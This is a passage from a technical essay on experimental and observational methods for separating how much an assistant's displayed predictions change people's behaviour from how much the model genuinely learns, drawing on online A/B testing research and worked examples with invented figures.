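After each session, participants rated how willing they were to take the model's advice. In the control group, this rating rose by about 0.08 points a session, or 0.32 points between the first day and the fifth, which is only about a third of the typical day-to-day variation in one person's answers. But the control model had no more information about its users on the fifth day than on the first, so the rise can't come from better information about them. Ratings of the model's competence, usefulness and closeness also rose, but ratings of how appropriate its replies were stayed flat, so people were not just giving higher marks for everything.

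The group with survey-based personalisation started 0.39 points below the control group and gained about 0.13 points a session, while the control group gained 0.08. The difference of 0.05 was barely statistically significant. A developer who had tested only the personalised version might have credited the whole rise to personalisation.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the low start was reactance, because a model that seems to know too much can feel intrusive. This can't explain why the group with conversation memory also started 0.34 points low, since its model had no memories to use on the first day. They suggest in a footnote that the cause may be instructions that both personalised models had and the control model lacked.

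The ratings are self-reports, and people may not have acted on the advice. The topic also changed every day, which could explain some of the rise if later topics were better suited to advice. A comparison group that had its first session on the fifth day, with the same topic, would have separated the effect of the four earlier conversations from other changes.

### Comparing people with different histories

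Google's search-advertising team built its experiments around comparisons of this kind to learn whether the ads people see now change how readily they click on ads months later. People may learn to ignore ads (ads blindness) or become more willing to click on them (ads sightedness). In their 2015 paper *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang introduced two designs for measuring these changes, which they also describe in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

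Suppose an ordinary A/B test gives some users the existing version (A) and others a new version with more ads (B). After three months, the difference in clicks combines the immediate effect of the extra ads with any change in people's attitude to ads. Tracking the difference over time doesn't separate the two, because the immediate effect also varies with the season and with other updates to the system. The lasting effects are often much smaller than the immediate ones, and Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to correct for the variation in the immediate effect with a statistical model.

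Their first design adds a *post-period*, in which both groups get the same version after months of different treatment. Companies normally use such a comparison, called an A/A test, to look for faults in their experiments, since groups treated identically should behave alike. Here, an A/A test before the experiment checks that the groups were alike to begin with, so any difference beyond chance in the post-period must come from what they experienced earlier.

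To apply this to a personal assistant, a developer could show predictions to one random group for eight weeks and none to another, then hide predictions from both in the ninth week. If the first group still behaves differently from the second, that difference is carry-over from the earlier predictions.

The post-period gives no results until the treatment ends, which may take months. The second design, called *cookie-cookie-day*, gives results along the way. It compares two groups that both get B on the same day. One group has had B since the start. Google picks the other afresh each day from a large pool of users who otherwise get A, so its members have almost no experience of B. Let $L_t$ be the average outcome on day $t$ among the long-exposed users and $N_t$ the average among the newly exposed ones. Then

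$$\text{user learning by day } t = L_t - N_t$$

"User learning" here means a change in the user, not in the model. Both groups use the same version on the same day, so a holiday or a software update affects them equally. The newly exposed users are new to B but not to Google, so the comparison doesn't mix their experience of B with their experience of search in general.

Hohnhold and colleagues applied the design to ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level, closing roughly the same fraction of the remaining gap each day. Willingness rose among people who had seen better ads and fell among those who had seen worse ones. Because the effects on smartphones were strong, Google cut the number of ads in its mobile interface by about half over two years.

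These results are good evidence that what a system displays can alter behaviour for months. Google repeated the studies over several years, and larger changes in treatment had larger effects. But the experiments measured averages across large groups, so a developer can't use them to determine how far any one person has adapted. Hohnhold and colleagues also found that the effects of user interface changes were much harder to model than those of ad quality changes, and displaying a prediction is partly an interface change.

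The second design is named after browser cookies, the small files Google used to tell users apart. Because a cookie identifies a browser rather than a person, someone with a phone and a laptop may get A on one and B on the other. This makes the groups more alike, so the experiment underestimates the effect. An assistant with user accounts largely avoids this problem, but someone in its unexposed group may still use another company's assistant at work.

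### Estimating user learning from an ordinary test

The cookie-cookie-day design needs a large pool of users and software that can reassign them every day. Microsoft runs more than a thousand online experiments a month, and few of the teams behind them would set this up. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, propose an estimate that works with an ordinary A/B test. Let $T_1$ and $T_t$ be the treatment group's average outcomes in the first period and in period $t$, and let $C_1$ and $C_t$ be the same averages for the control group. The estimate is

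$$\text{user learning by period } t = (T_t - T_1) - (C_t - C_1)$$

This method is called difference-in-differences. The control group's change shows how much change to expect from the passage of time alone, and subtracting it leaves the change that built up with exposure.

One of their examples is a test on the Microsoft News homepage in which a button that opened Outlook.com, an email site, opened a mail app instead. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the button beside it by 27% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. The extra clicks on the button fell quickly from day to day, and Sadeghi and colleagues believe that confused users kept clicking in the hope of reaching their email. Microsoft stopped the test early. A developer who judges an assistant by its first week could similarly overestimate its value, or underestimate it if people are slow to adopt something they later find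 useful.

Sadeghi and colleagues model the average outcome as the sum of a baseline, an effect of the date that is the same for everyone, an immediate effect of the treatment, and a learned effect that depends on how long the user has had the treatment. They assume that the immediate effect does not vary with the date. If it does, their estimate of user learning will include that variation.

Suppose a calendar assistant's suggestions are useful during term but not in the holidays. If a test begins in term and ends in the holidays, the treatment group's acceptances fall for a reason that doesn't apply to the control group. Difference-in-differences would make it look as if users had grown tired of the assistant. A cookie-cookie-day comparison wouldn't, because both groups would have the same suggestions in the holidays. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of difference-in-differences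 but say it rarely biases the estimate much in practice. That may be less true of a personal assistant, since its value depends on what its user is busy with.

Researchers disagree about which of the two methods is more precise. Sadeghi and colleagues report more statistical power for difference-in-differences, partly because it doesn't split users into extra groups. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result in simulations based on the clicks of 41,768 users. The average 95% confidence interval was 1.08 wide with difference-in-differences, 0.76 with cookie-cookie-day, and 0.38 with the paper's own method, which combines the estimates from every group of users who joined at the same time and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

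The set-up of these simulations probably explains the disagreement. Users joined throughout the test, but the difference-in-differences estimate used only those who joined on the first day. A developer who starts all participants together wouldn't lose data that way.

### When the system adapts too

All these methods assume that old and new users of B get the same product on a given day. That assumption fails if the product is personalised. Someone who has used a music service for three months has different habits from a newcomer, but also gets different songs, because the service has had time to learn their taste. In *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (2023), Munro and colleagues show that this biases the cookie-cookie-day comparison as a measure of user learning.

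Their causal model is non-parametric, meaning that it assumes no particular formula for how people act. Earlier treatment can affect what a person does today through what the person has learned and through what the system has learned about them. For an assistant, we can write this as

$$Y_t = f(W_t, H_t, P_t)$$

where $Y_t$ is the outcome on day $t$, $W_t$ is whether the assistant shows suggestions that day, $H_t$ stands for the habits and expectations that the person has acquired, and $P_t$ is the state of the personalised model. The cookie-cookie-day comparison then measures

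$$f(1, H_{\text{long}}, P_{\text{long}}) - f(1, H_{\text{new}}, P_{\text{new}})$$

Habits and personalisation both differ between the two terms. To separate them, we can add and subtract the outcome for someone with long-standing habits and a newcomer's model:

$$\underbrace{f(1, H_{\text{long}}, P_{\text{new}}) - f(1, H_{\text{new}}, P_{\text{new}})}_{\text{change in the person}} + \underbrace{f(1, H_{\text{long}}, P_{\text{long}}) - f(1, H_{\text{long}}, P_{\text{new}})}_{\text{change in the system}}$$

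The added term, $f(1, H_{\text{long}}, P_{\text{new}})$, describes a situation that doesn't arise in normal use, because no service gives its long-standing users a newcomer's recommendations, so more data from the same experiment won't help. A post-period has the same problem if the service restores one version for everyone but keeps what it has learned about each person.

Munro and colleagues propose experiments that intervene in the personalisation to create the missing situations. For the music service, this could work as follows, using invented figures for the share of suggested songs that people play to the end.

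| | Newcomer's generic suggestions | Personalised suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exposed users | 25% | 33% |
| Long-exposed users | 31% | 40% |

In the cookie-cookie-day comparison, newcomers finish 25% of suggestions and long-standing users finish 40%, a difference of 15 points. To split this difference, the service resets the personalisation of some randomly chosen long-standing users. They finish 31% of the generic suggestions, 6 points more than newcomers, which is the change in the users. Restoring their personalisation adds the other 9 points.

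The 33% cell is harder to fill. The service could learn someone's taste for three months before making any suggestions. But its model would have no data on how that person reacts to suggestions, so it wouldn't be quite the same as a long-standing user's model.

In simulations, the new designs recovered the separate effects of user learning and personalisation. This is evidence that the designs work when the causal model is right, but it doesn't establish how large the bias is in real products. Munro and colleagues also show that, with further assumptions about the form of the learning and personalisation effects, researchers can estimate long-term effects from a medium-length experiment.

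For a measure such as songs played, these interventions give some users worse suggestions. Accuracy on withheld occasions is easier to separate into the person's adaptation and the model's learning. Silent predictions don't affect what the person does, so a developer can score an old model and a new one on the same action.

### An eight-week trial

The following trial, with invented results, combines random withholding, a group that never sees predictions and a frozen model. A developer recruits people who agree to have their actions logged, and trains a first model for each person before showing any predictions. The developer then assigns each person to the exposed group or the never-shown group by coin toss.

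In the exposed group, the assistant shows most predictions and withholds a random share. In the never-shown group, it withholds every prediction but keeps learning from what people do. For everyone, it also logs the predictions of a frozen copy of the week-one model. The frozen model's scores for exposed people come only from occasions when the assistant withheld its prediction.

| What the developer scores | Week one | Week eight | Change |
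|---|---|---|---|
| Live model, prediction shown | 50% | 68% | +18 |
| Live model, withheld from the same people | 44% | 56% | +12 |
| Live model, people never shown anything | 44% | 49% | +5 |
| Frozen model, exposed people | 44% | 48% | +4 |
| Frozen model, never-shown people | 44% | 43% | −1 |

An ordinary online evaluation would report only the first row, a gain of 18 points. The next two rows divide it:

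$$18 = \underbrace{(68-56) - (50-44)}_{6} + \underbrace{(56-44) - (49-44)}_{7} + \underbrace{(49-44)}_{5}$$

The first 6 points come from a larger display effect, since showing a prediction raised accuracy by 6 points in week one and by 12 in week eight. The next 7 points come from exposure, because the live model improved on withheld occasions by 12 points in the exposed group but by only 5 in the never-shown group. The last 5 points are the improvement in the never-shown group, where nobody saw a prediction.

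The middle term is a difference-in-differences estimate. If the assistant hid predictions from both groups at the end of week eight, accuracy would be 56% in one group and 49% in the other. Comparing the groups in this post-period would give the same estimate, 7 percentage points, because both began at 44%.

Those 7 points can't all count as carry-over in the person. Each exposed person's model has learned from behaviour that its own predictions influenced and from the person's reactions to those predictions, so it differs from what it would otherwise have been. Munro and colleagues identified this bias, and the frozen model helps correct for it.

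By week eight, the frozen model predicts exposed people correctly 48% of the time and never-shown people 43% of the time. It learned nothing in either group, and random assignment gives both groups the same drift on average. The 5-point difference must therefore come from a change in the exposed people's behaviour, which now fits the model they started with better. They may have adopted particular behaviours it predicted, such as answering email first thing. Or the assistant may have made their days more regular in general, which would make them easier for almost any model to predict.

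That leaves 2 of the 7 points. On withheld occasions, the live model beats the frozen one by 8 points in the exposed group (56 against 48) but by only 6 in the never-shown group (49 against 43). Part of this 2-point difference may be real learning, because the exposed group's reactions gave the model information it couldn't get by observation alone. For instance, a dismissed suggestion to start a video call could reveal that someone prefers the phone. The rest may be conformity to predictions that the model began to make only after week one, which would raise the live model's score but not the frozen one's. The trial as described can't show how much of the difference comes from each.

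To narrow this down, the developer could add a group of exposed people who see the frozen model's predictions for all eight weeks, while the live model learns without showing its own. These people could not conform to newer predictions because they would never see any. If the live model's lead over the frozen one were still 8 points in this group, conformity to newer predictions would be an unlikely source of the extra 2. If the lead fell to 6, showing the newer predictions must have mattered, though possibly because the model learned from people's reactions to them.

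In the never-shown group, the frozen model's accuracy fell from 44% to 43%, so drift made people slightly harder to predict. The live model reached 49% on the same behaviour, so learning added 6 points. This is the gain on week-eight behaviour, and the two-by-two table in an earlier section showed that the gain could be different on week-one behaviour.

So learning accounts for 6 of the 18 points in the online score, or at most 8 if the undivided 2 points all came from learning from feedback. This assumes that neither part of the 2 is negative. The frozen model alone would not have been enough to show this. Its 4-point rise among exposed people understates how far they moved toward its predictions, because drift lowered the model's score over the same period, and only the never-shown group reveals that drift.

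Every part of the frozen copy must stay fixed during the trial. An assistant like Coco stores what it learns as written rules in its prompt, so the developer has to preserve those as well as the model's weights. If the assistant looks up examples from the person's history, the frozen copy should use the history as it stood in week one. Like the live model, it still needs the person's latest actions as input so that it has something current to predict from. If the assistant depends on another company's language model, that company may update the model partway through the trial.

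The groups also have to be fairly large, because the 7-point and 2-point estimates compare different people. Let $\Delta$ be the difference to detect and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between people in the quantity being compared, including measurement noise. For 80% power, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

people. If $\sigma$ is 10 points, detecting the 7-point effect of exposure takes 32 people in each group, but detecting the 2-point remainder takes 392.

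Members of a never-shown group may also quit, because they let software watch them for eight weeks and get nothing in return. Promising them the assistant afterwards gives them a reason to stay. Giving it to them in week nine also lets the developer compare them with long-exposed users while both groups see predictions, as in the cookie-cookie-day design. Knowing about the silent predictions may still affect how they behave, but if both groups know, that effect should largely cancel out in the comparison.

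### Washout periods

The trial shows that exposure changed people by week eight, but not whether the change will last. To find out, the developer can add a washout period, during which the assistant hides all predictions from both groups, and check whether the 7-point gap closes. The live model should stop updating when the washout begins. Otherwise it would learn from the person's returning habits, and the gap could change because of the model.

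Suppose the gap is 7 points when the washout starts, 4 points two weeks later and 2.8 points after four weeks. Sadeghi and colleagues and Simionato and colleagues both fit exponential curves to effects like this. Applied to the washout, the curve is

$$\text{gap}(t) = \gamma + \alpha e^{-\beta t}$$

where $\gamma$ is the part of the gap that lasts, $\alpha$ is the part that fades and $\beta$ is how fast it fades. These three readings give a lasting gap of 2 points. The distance above that level falls from 5 points to 2 and then to 0.8, so each two-week period removes 60% of what remained.

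But the estimate depends heavily on the last reading. If that reading had been 2.5 points instead of 2.8, the same curve would give a lasting gap of 1 point. No realistic trial could measure a gap to within 0.3 points, so the developer would need a longer washout or many more people before claiming that any of the effect was permanent. It would be safer to report that more than half the gap had closed within four weeks.

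The first days after predictions stop may also be unusual. Someone who relied on the assistant to reopen their documents will search for them, which makes their actions harder to predict for a while. A developer can exclude those days from the analysis if they decide how many to exclude before seeing the results.

Experiments that switch each person between two versions also commonly include a washout period. It lets short-lived effects such as annoyance at a recent run of bad suggestions fade, but it can't undo lasting habits. Comparing separate groups avoids this problem.

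### People who leave

Participants drop out of long trials, and those who remain are rarely typical. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, warn that survivorship, selection bias, lost cookies and apparent trends can each produce results unrelated to the treatment. Sadeghi and colleagues faced the same problem when they plotted the homepage test by number of days of exposure, because only the most loyal users had been exposed on five separate days. If loyal users responded differently from the start, the effect would seem to change with exposure even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

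Simionato and colleagues simulated a streaming service that adds advertisements between programmes. Users clicked more at first, then learned to ignore the ads, and some left. In the first week, the change seemed to add 0.32 clicks per active user. An analysis of only the users who remained would have missed the long-term harm, because the estimated effect on them was close to zero, at 0.02. The total effect, which includes the clicks lost from users who left, was a loss of 0.70 clicks per user.

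Counting absent users as zero makes sense for clicks, because someone who has left makes none, but not for accuracy. After a person uninstalls an assistant, a model could still predict their behavior well or badly, but the developer no longer has a record of it.

Suppose that the exposed group in the eight-week trial started with 100 people, 20 quit, and the 56% in week eight is the average for the 80 who stayed. Suppose also that nobody left the never-shown group. If the 20 who quit would have scored 30% in week eight, the whole exposed group's average would have been 50.8%, and the effect of exposure would shrink from 7 points to 1.8. If they would have scored 56% like the others, the effect would stay at 7 points. The dropout rate is 20% in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine the effect.

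Early records help somewhat. If the 20 who left averaged 30% in week one, when the whole group averaged 44%, the 80 who stayed must have averaged 47.5%. Their accuracy then rose by 8.5 points, not 12, and the other 3.5 points appeared only because people who were hard to predict had left. Scoring the same people in both weeks removes this error. It doesn't address the possibility that people who go along with an assistant's predictions may be more likely to keep it, so the effect among those who stay could still be larger than the effect on everyone who tried it.

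*Tailored to you* has a modest version of this problem. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 108 didn't finish all five, and the researchers analysed only those who finished. Because the same 992 people contributed to every session, dropout can't have produced the rise in their willingness to take advice. Dropout rates didn't differ significantly between the three groups, but different kinds of people may still have left each group, and the rise may not apply to those who quit.

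Keeping people in the study after they stop using the assistant is better. Many who turn off the predictions might agree to let silent logging continue, especially if they are paid. The developer should then keep counting them in their randomly assigned group, even though they no longer see predictions. This preserves the randomized comparison and gives the average effect of offering someone the assistant. For people who remove the software, the developer can only report a range, as in the example of the 20 who quit.

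## Estimating the split from records when nothing was randomised

The designs in the last two sections only work if a developer assigned something at random, and often nobody did. A company may have two years of logs from an assistant that displayed every prediction it made, or an outside researcher may have only the data that users agreed to export. Such records sometimes contain enough accidental variation to estimate how much the predictions changed behaviour, but in some cases no amount of data would be enough.

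### Opposite explanations for the same records

Suppose the running app has settled on its stable forecasts of 76.7% for every dry day and 23.3% for every wet day, and the runner goes out at those same rates. At least three explanations fit this log perfectly.

| Explanation | Runs on dry days (forecast 76.7%) | Runs on wet days (forecast 23.3%) | Runs on dry days if the app displayed 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
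| Only the weather affects her | 76.7% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Only the forecast affects her | 76.7% | 23.3% | 50% |
| Both do (the formula used earlier) | 76.7% | 23.3% | 70% |

In the first explanation, the app has learned her habits, and in the second, she would have followed any forecast. We could use the last column to tell the explanations apart, but the app never displayed 50% on a dry day, so even ten more years of the same log would not rule out any of the three.

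Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that this problem is general. The quantity they want is the average outcome $Y$ for someone with features $x$ if the system displays the prediction $\hat y$:

$$M(x, \hat y) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X = x,\ \mathrm{do}(\hat Y = \hat y)\,]$$

The "do" means that somebody sets the prediction to $\hat y$, whatever the model would have computed. If the model is a fixed function $f$ of the features, each $x$ appears in the records with only one prediction, $f(x)$. A rule that ignores the display and always gives $M(x, f(x))$ then fits the records exactly as well as the truth does. The records lack overlap, the statistical term for similar situations occurring with different predictions. Logging more about the person doesn't help, because the extra detail only lets the analyst reconstruct the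 prediction more exactly.

### Noise, categories and complexity

The simplest source of overlap is noise. If the app adds a random amount between −5 and +5 points to each forecast, its records contain a smaller version of the earlier experiment, in which the forecast was 60% on some dry mornings and 80% on others. The analyst can use these records to estimate how the runner responds to forecasts from 71.7% to 81.7%, but not to a forecast of 50%. A company might add such noise to protect privacy. An assistant that samples its predictions from a language model may already have some, though very little when the model is nearly certain.

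Predictions displayed as categories can also help. Suppose the app computes a score from temperature, wind and rain, and displays "likely to run" when the score passes 50. Her inclination to run presumably changes smoothly as the weather improves, but the message changes abruptly at 50. If how often she runs also jumps there, the message probably caused the jump. To extend the estimate to days far from the threshold, the analyst has to assume that the effects of the weather and the message simply add together.

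The forecast's effect can also be estimated when the model is more complex than the behaviour it predicts. Suppose an app predicts how many minutes someone will practise the piano, based on her free hours that evening, $x$. Unknown to the analyst, she practises for $10x + 0.5\hat y$ minutes, where $\hat y$ is the forecast she sees. If the app displays $\hat y = 20x$, she practises for $20x$ minutes, and the analyst can't separate the effect of her free time from that of the forecast. But if the app displays $\hat y = 20x + 2x^2$, she practises for $20x + x^2$ minutes. An analyst who knows that the effect of free time alone is linear can attribute the $x^2$ term to the forecast. The coefficient on $x^2$ is 1 in her practice and 2 in the forecast, so each extra minute in the forecast adds half a minute of practice.

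The straight line is a lot to assume about a person. A model trained on someone's behaviour gets its shape from that behaviour, so a curve in the model is usually evidence of a curve in the person. Retraining also removes the complexity that this method needs. Let $g(x)$ be her unassisted practice and $\beta$ the effect of each forecast minute. A flexible model that has reached a stable point predicts her average practice exactly, so

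$$\hat y = g(x) + \beta \hat y, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \hat y = \frac{g(x)}{1-\beta}$$

The forecast is then a rescaled copy of her unassisted behaviour, as $20x$ is of $10x$, so the model has none of the errors in shape that the method uses.

When one of these conditions holds, the analyst can use ordinary supervised learning. They train a second model to predict the outcome from the features and the displayed prediction, then give it the predictions another system would have displayed. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this predicting from predictions.

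They tested it on US Census data about people's characteristics and incomes, but used a formula to simulate how predictions would change the outcomes. In the main tests, the second model had 200,000 training records. When the original predictions were a fixed linear function of the features, the second model attributed everything to the prediction, and then did worse under a new predictor than a model that ignored predictions. When the researchers added even slight noise, gave the original model squared terms or rounded its output, the second model did about as well as one trained on data from the new predictor.

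These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real people, because a formula generated every response to a prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found that errors grew as the new predictor moved further from the old one, and they recommend changing a model gradually. Their assumption that predictions don't alter the features is a more serious problem, because it may not hold for a model like LongNAP, which works from a person's recent actions.

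### Using the assistant's memory

Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, build this feedback into their model. Let $x_t$ be what a person does in week $t$, and let $u_t$ be what the platform recommends:

$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}) + g(u_{t-1}) + \xi_t, \qquad u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t-1})$$

The term $\xi_t$ covers chance events, such as a news story or a new trend, that Cheng and colleagues call consumption shocks. They want to estimate the steerability of consumption, which is how much average behaviour would have differed if the platform had recommended one thing instead of another the week before.

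Suppose two people each listen to ten hours of jazz this week. One of them also listened to a lot of jazz last week, because a friend was visiting. The music service smooths its recommendations over time, so it still recommends four more jazz albums to her than to the other listener. If she then listens to 1.2 hours more jazz than the other listener next week, each extra recommendation added an average of 0.3 hours. With a single user, an analyst would compare similar weeks instead of similar people.

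This comparison assumes that the shocks are independent from week to week and varied enough to produce any level of listening. It also assumes that the service responds to listening and carries some of its response over to the next week, and that last week's listening affects next week's only through this week's listening and recommendations. Under these assumptions, Cheng and colleagues prove that shocks in two consecutive weeks are enough to determine the effect. One shock isn't enough in general, because the service may then make only one recommendation for each level of listening. But one can be enough if every relationship is linear and the analyst has a longer record.

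In the linear case, Cheng and colleagues propose a two-stage regression. Write next week's behaviour as $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + \xi_{t+1}$, where $B$ is the effect of the recommendations, and let $C$ be the platform's response to current behaviour. Then

$$x_{t+1} - (A + BC)\,x_t = B\,(u_t - Cx_t) + \xi_{t+1}$$

The analyst estimates $C$ and $A + BC$ from the start of the record, when the platform has no earlier recommendations to carry over. The analyst also subtracts what current behaviour predicts from both the recommendations and next week's behaviour, which leaves only the variation from the platform's memory and chance. Regressing the remaining behaviour on the remaining recommendations then estimates $B$. Under further technical conditions, the average squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of records.

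Cheng and colleagues' test on real data used avocado sales records from two US regions between 2015 and 2018, with price as the platform's action and sales as consumption. They classed prices and sales as high or low and adjusted for sales history, varying the number of past periods they included. With one past period, the data covered every combination of price and sales history, and the estimates imply that sales were about 17% higher at low prices than at high ones. With nine past periods, 73 of the 145 sales histories in the data never occurred with a high price, so they couldn't compute the effect.

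Short histories therefore make the comparison possible, but the test can't show that the comparison is correct, because nobody knew the true effect. The method works only if the platform's recommendations still depend on past events that no longer affect the person directly. That is doubtful for habits, because the friend's visit may have left the listener with a lasting taste for jazz, and the method would wrongly attribute the effect of that taste to the recommendations. Cheng and colleagues suggest including long-term habits in $x_t$, such as the share of clicks in each category. But every added detail makes comparable cases rarer, which is why the avocado estimates failed.

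### Performative power and display thresholds

Instead of reconstructing a person's full response to predictions, an analyst can look for a lower limit on it. This is how Hardt and colleagues propose to measure performative power, the firm's ability to change behaviour. For a firm with $n$ users, their definition amounts to

$$P = \sup_{k}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[d(y_i,\, y_i(k))\big]$$

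Here $y_i$ is what user $i$ does now, $y_i(k)$ is what they would do if the firm took action $k$, and $d$ measures how far apart the two are. The formula averages this distance over all users and takes the largest average any available action could produce, so the effect of any single action is a lower bound on $P$. Distances are never negative, so one user's conformity and another's reactance both add to the total, although they would cancel in a display effect.

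Thresholds often reveal the effect of one action. A platform may give each item a continuous score and rank items by score, so two items with nearly equal scores can end up in different slots. Hardt and colleagues use a study of search advertisements by Narayanan and Kalyanam that compares such near-tied advertisements. Being in the top slot instead of the second raised clicks per display by 0.0048, or 21%, from the second slot's rate of 0.0233. This increase is a lower bound on the search engine's power over clicks if the advertisements one person sees don't affect what others click.

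A personal assistant has a similar threshold if it displays a prediction only when its confidence $s$ reaches a cut-off $c$. One of the conditions in the keyboard experiment worked this way. The analyst can fit a line on each side of the cut-off and measure the gap between them:

$$\text{match} = a + \tau\,\mathbf{1}[s \ge c] + b_1(s-c) + b_2(s-c)\,\mathbf{1}[s \ge c]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[s \ge c]$ equals 1 when the assistant displays the prediction and 0 otherwise, so $\tau$ is the display effect at the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 60%, and the fitted accuracy is 57% just below it and 66% just above. A prediction with 59.9% confidence should be almost as accurate as one with 60.1%, so the 9-point jump is probably a display effect.

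This design works only if the assistant logs the predictions it doesn't display. Whether the prediction is displayed must be the only thing that changes at the cut-off, so the design fails if the assistant also starts acting on its predictions there. If the assistant moves its cut-off in response to the user, the log must contain the cut-off that applied on each occasion.

The estimate applies only to borderline predictions. People may follow confident predictions more readily, or these may mostly concern routines that no display would change. Borderline cases also accumulate slowly. Detecting a 12-point display effect took 506 occasions in the earlier calculation. If an assistant makes 20 predictions a day and two fall close to the cut-off, collecting 506 borderline cases takes more than eight months, and fitting the lines requires even more data.

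### A randomised check from outside the company

Outsiders can sometimes run their own randomised experiment instead of relying on thresholds that a company happens to use. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, did this to measure the performative power of online search. Their browser extension, Powermeter, makes small random changes to how search results appear on the user's screen, to imitate updates to the search engine's ranking algorithm. According to its Chrome Web Store page, the extension records the number of clicks with each arrangement but doesn't store search queries or information about the websites visited.

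The random changes separate the effect of a result's position from the effect of its relevance, which ordinary click records can't do because search engines put the results they consider most relevant first. The measured effect is a lower bound on the search engine's power, and measuring it doesn't require the company's cooperation. The experiment's case study was the European Commission's antitrust investigation of Google's comparison shopping service, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik*.

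A similar tool could randomly hide a desktop assistant's pop-ups, but it would still need the text of each hidden suggestion to compare it with what the user did. An assistant like Coco treats an expired pop-up as a rejection, so unless the tool prevents this, the assistant might learn from the hidden pop-ups that the user dislikes its suggestions.

### Simulating how a person would have changed

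Analysts can also use old records to model how people change, then simulate how those people would change under a different system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) does this for a recommender that repeatedly offers a list of items and records which one the user chooses.

Nobody can observe the user's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues assume a rule that connects them to choices. If $u_t$ represents the user's preferences and $x$ an item, both as lists of numbers, then

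$$\Pr(x \mid \text{list}, u_t) \propto \Pr(x \text{ in list})\; e^{\beta\, x \cdot u_t}$$

The user is more likely to choose an item if it is common in the list or matches their preferences well, and $\beta$ sets how consistently they choose the best match. A neural network estimates the user's current preferences from the history of lists and choices. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates, combined with this choice rule, make the recorded choices likely.

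To simulate a new recommender, the analyst uses the network to estimate the user's preferences, generates a list with the new recommender and draws a choice from the rule. The analyst then adds the list and the choice to the history as if they were real, and repeats the process. Carroll and colleagues also simulate a recommender that offers random items, as an approximation to having no recommender, and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts. The equivalent for a personal assistant would be to simulate the person with every prediction hidden.

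All their results come from simulated users, because testing the method requires knowing people's true preferences. They generated 10,000 histories of ten choices each and used 7,500 of them for training. On the remaining histories, the network estimated preferences almost as well as a method that was given the exact model of how the simulated users changed. It still did well when the researchers gave it a somewhat incorrect choice rule. Its estimates of the average changes under random recommendations were also close, though none of its training histories came from a random recommender.

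The network was less accurate for recommenders that strongly shifted users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues used it to train two recommenders, one only to maximise long-term engagement and one with a penalty for shifting preferences. They scored each by how well the items it chose matched users' current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have had with random recommendations.

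| Recommender | Score estimated by the network | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises engagement | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| Also penalised for shifting preferences | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The network ranked the two correctly, but it made the first look more than twice as good as it was. If the same happened with real users, an analyst would underestimate the harm from the systems that change people most.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably change in more complicated ways, and that they designed the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from shifting preferences. Their approach doesn't avoid the identification problem. Their histories came from a mixture of recommenders, and they hope that real companies' logs are similarly diverse. If one fixed assistant produced the whole log and displayed every prediction, a simulation with predictions hidden would depend more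 on the analyst's assumptions about the person than on evidence.

### What ordinary usage logs can support

Suppose an analyst knows only that an assistant displayed all its predictions and that 68% of them matched what the person did. Without further assumptions, anywhere from 0% to 100% of the same predictions could have matched if they had been hidden. If the analyst assumes that displaying a prediction never turns a match into a miss, the range narrows to between 0% and 68%, and more detailed logs can narrow it further.

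| What the log contains | What an analyst can estimate |
|---|---|
| Accepted and dismissed suggestions only | How often the user accepted what the assistant displayed |
| All features, actions and displayed predictions, from a fixed model | Accuracy in use, and how well another model fits the same behaviour |
| The same, with random noise in the predictions | The effect of displaying somewhat different predictions |
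| The same, with hidden predictions below a confidence cut-off | The display effect for borderline predictions |
| Many weeks of actions and recommendations from a system with memory | The effect of the recommendations, if older habits have no direct effect |

An analyst with a good log of next actions can use the identity to calculate the learning term, but can't use the log alone to divide the rest of the change in the score between steering and drift. So a rising online score is evidence neither that the assistant understands people better nor that people are conforming to its predictions.

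When an update changes the model's prediction for a situation, a person who then behaves differently may be responding to the new prediction, or may have changed for other reasons in the meantime. Comparing users who received the update at different times can help separate these explanations. If the company updated some accounts a month early for reasons unrelated to their owners' behaviour, such as which server stored their data, the other accounts provide a comparison group for that month. If it gave the update first to people who volunteered to test it, the two groups may have differed from the start.

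## Choosing and training models on a score that conformity can raise

Developers use accuracy scores to decide which model to release and how to train the next one. If they measure accuracy on people who can see the predictions, these decisions favour models that people conform to, even if no developer wants to influence anyone.

Suppose that a developer compares two personal models, with these invented results:

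| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when withheld | 60% | 50% |
| Display effect | 5 points | 20 points |
| Accuracy when shown | 65% | 70% |

An ordinary online comparison gives only the last row, so the developer releases B. But if carry-over is negligible, A is 10 points better at predicting unassisted behaviour. B may suggest things that are easy to go along with, such as answering the next email. Random assignment and larger samples don't prevent this mistake. It would matter most if the assistant later started acting on its predictions without showing them first, because B's actions would then match what the person would have done only half the time.

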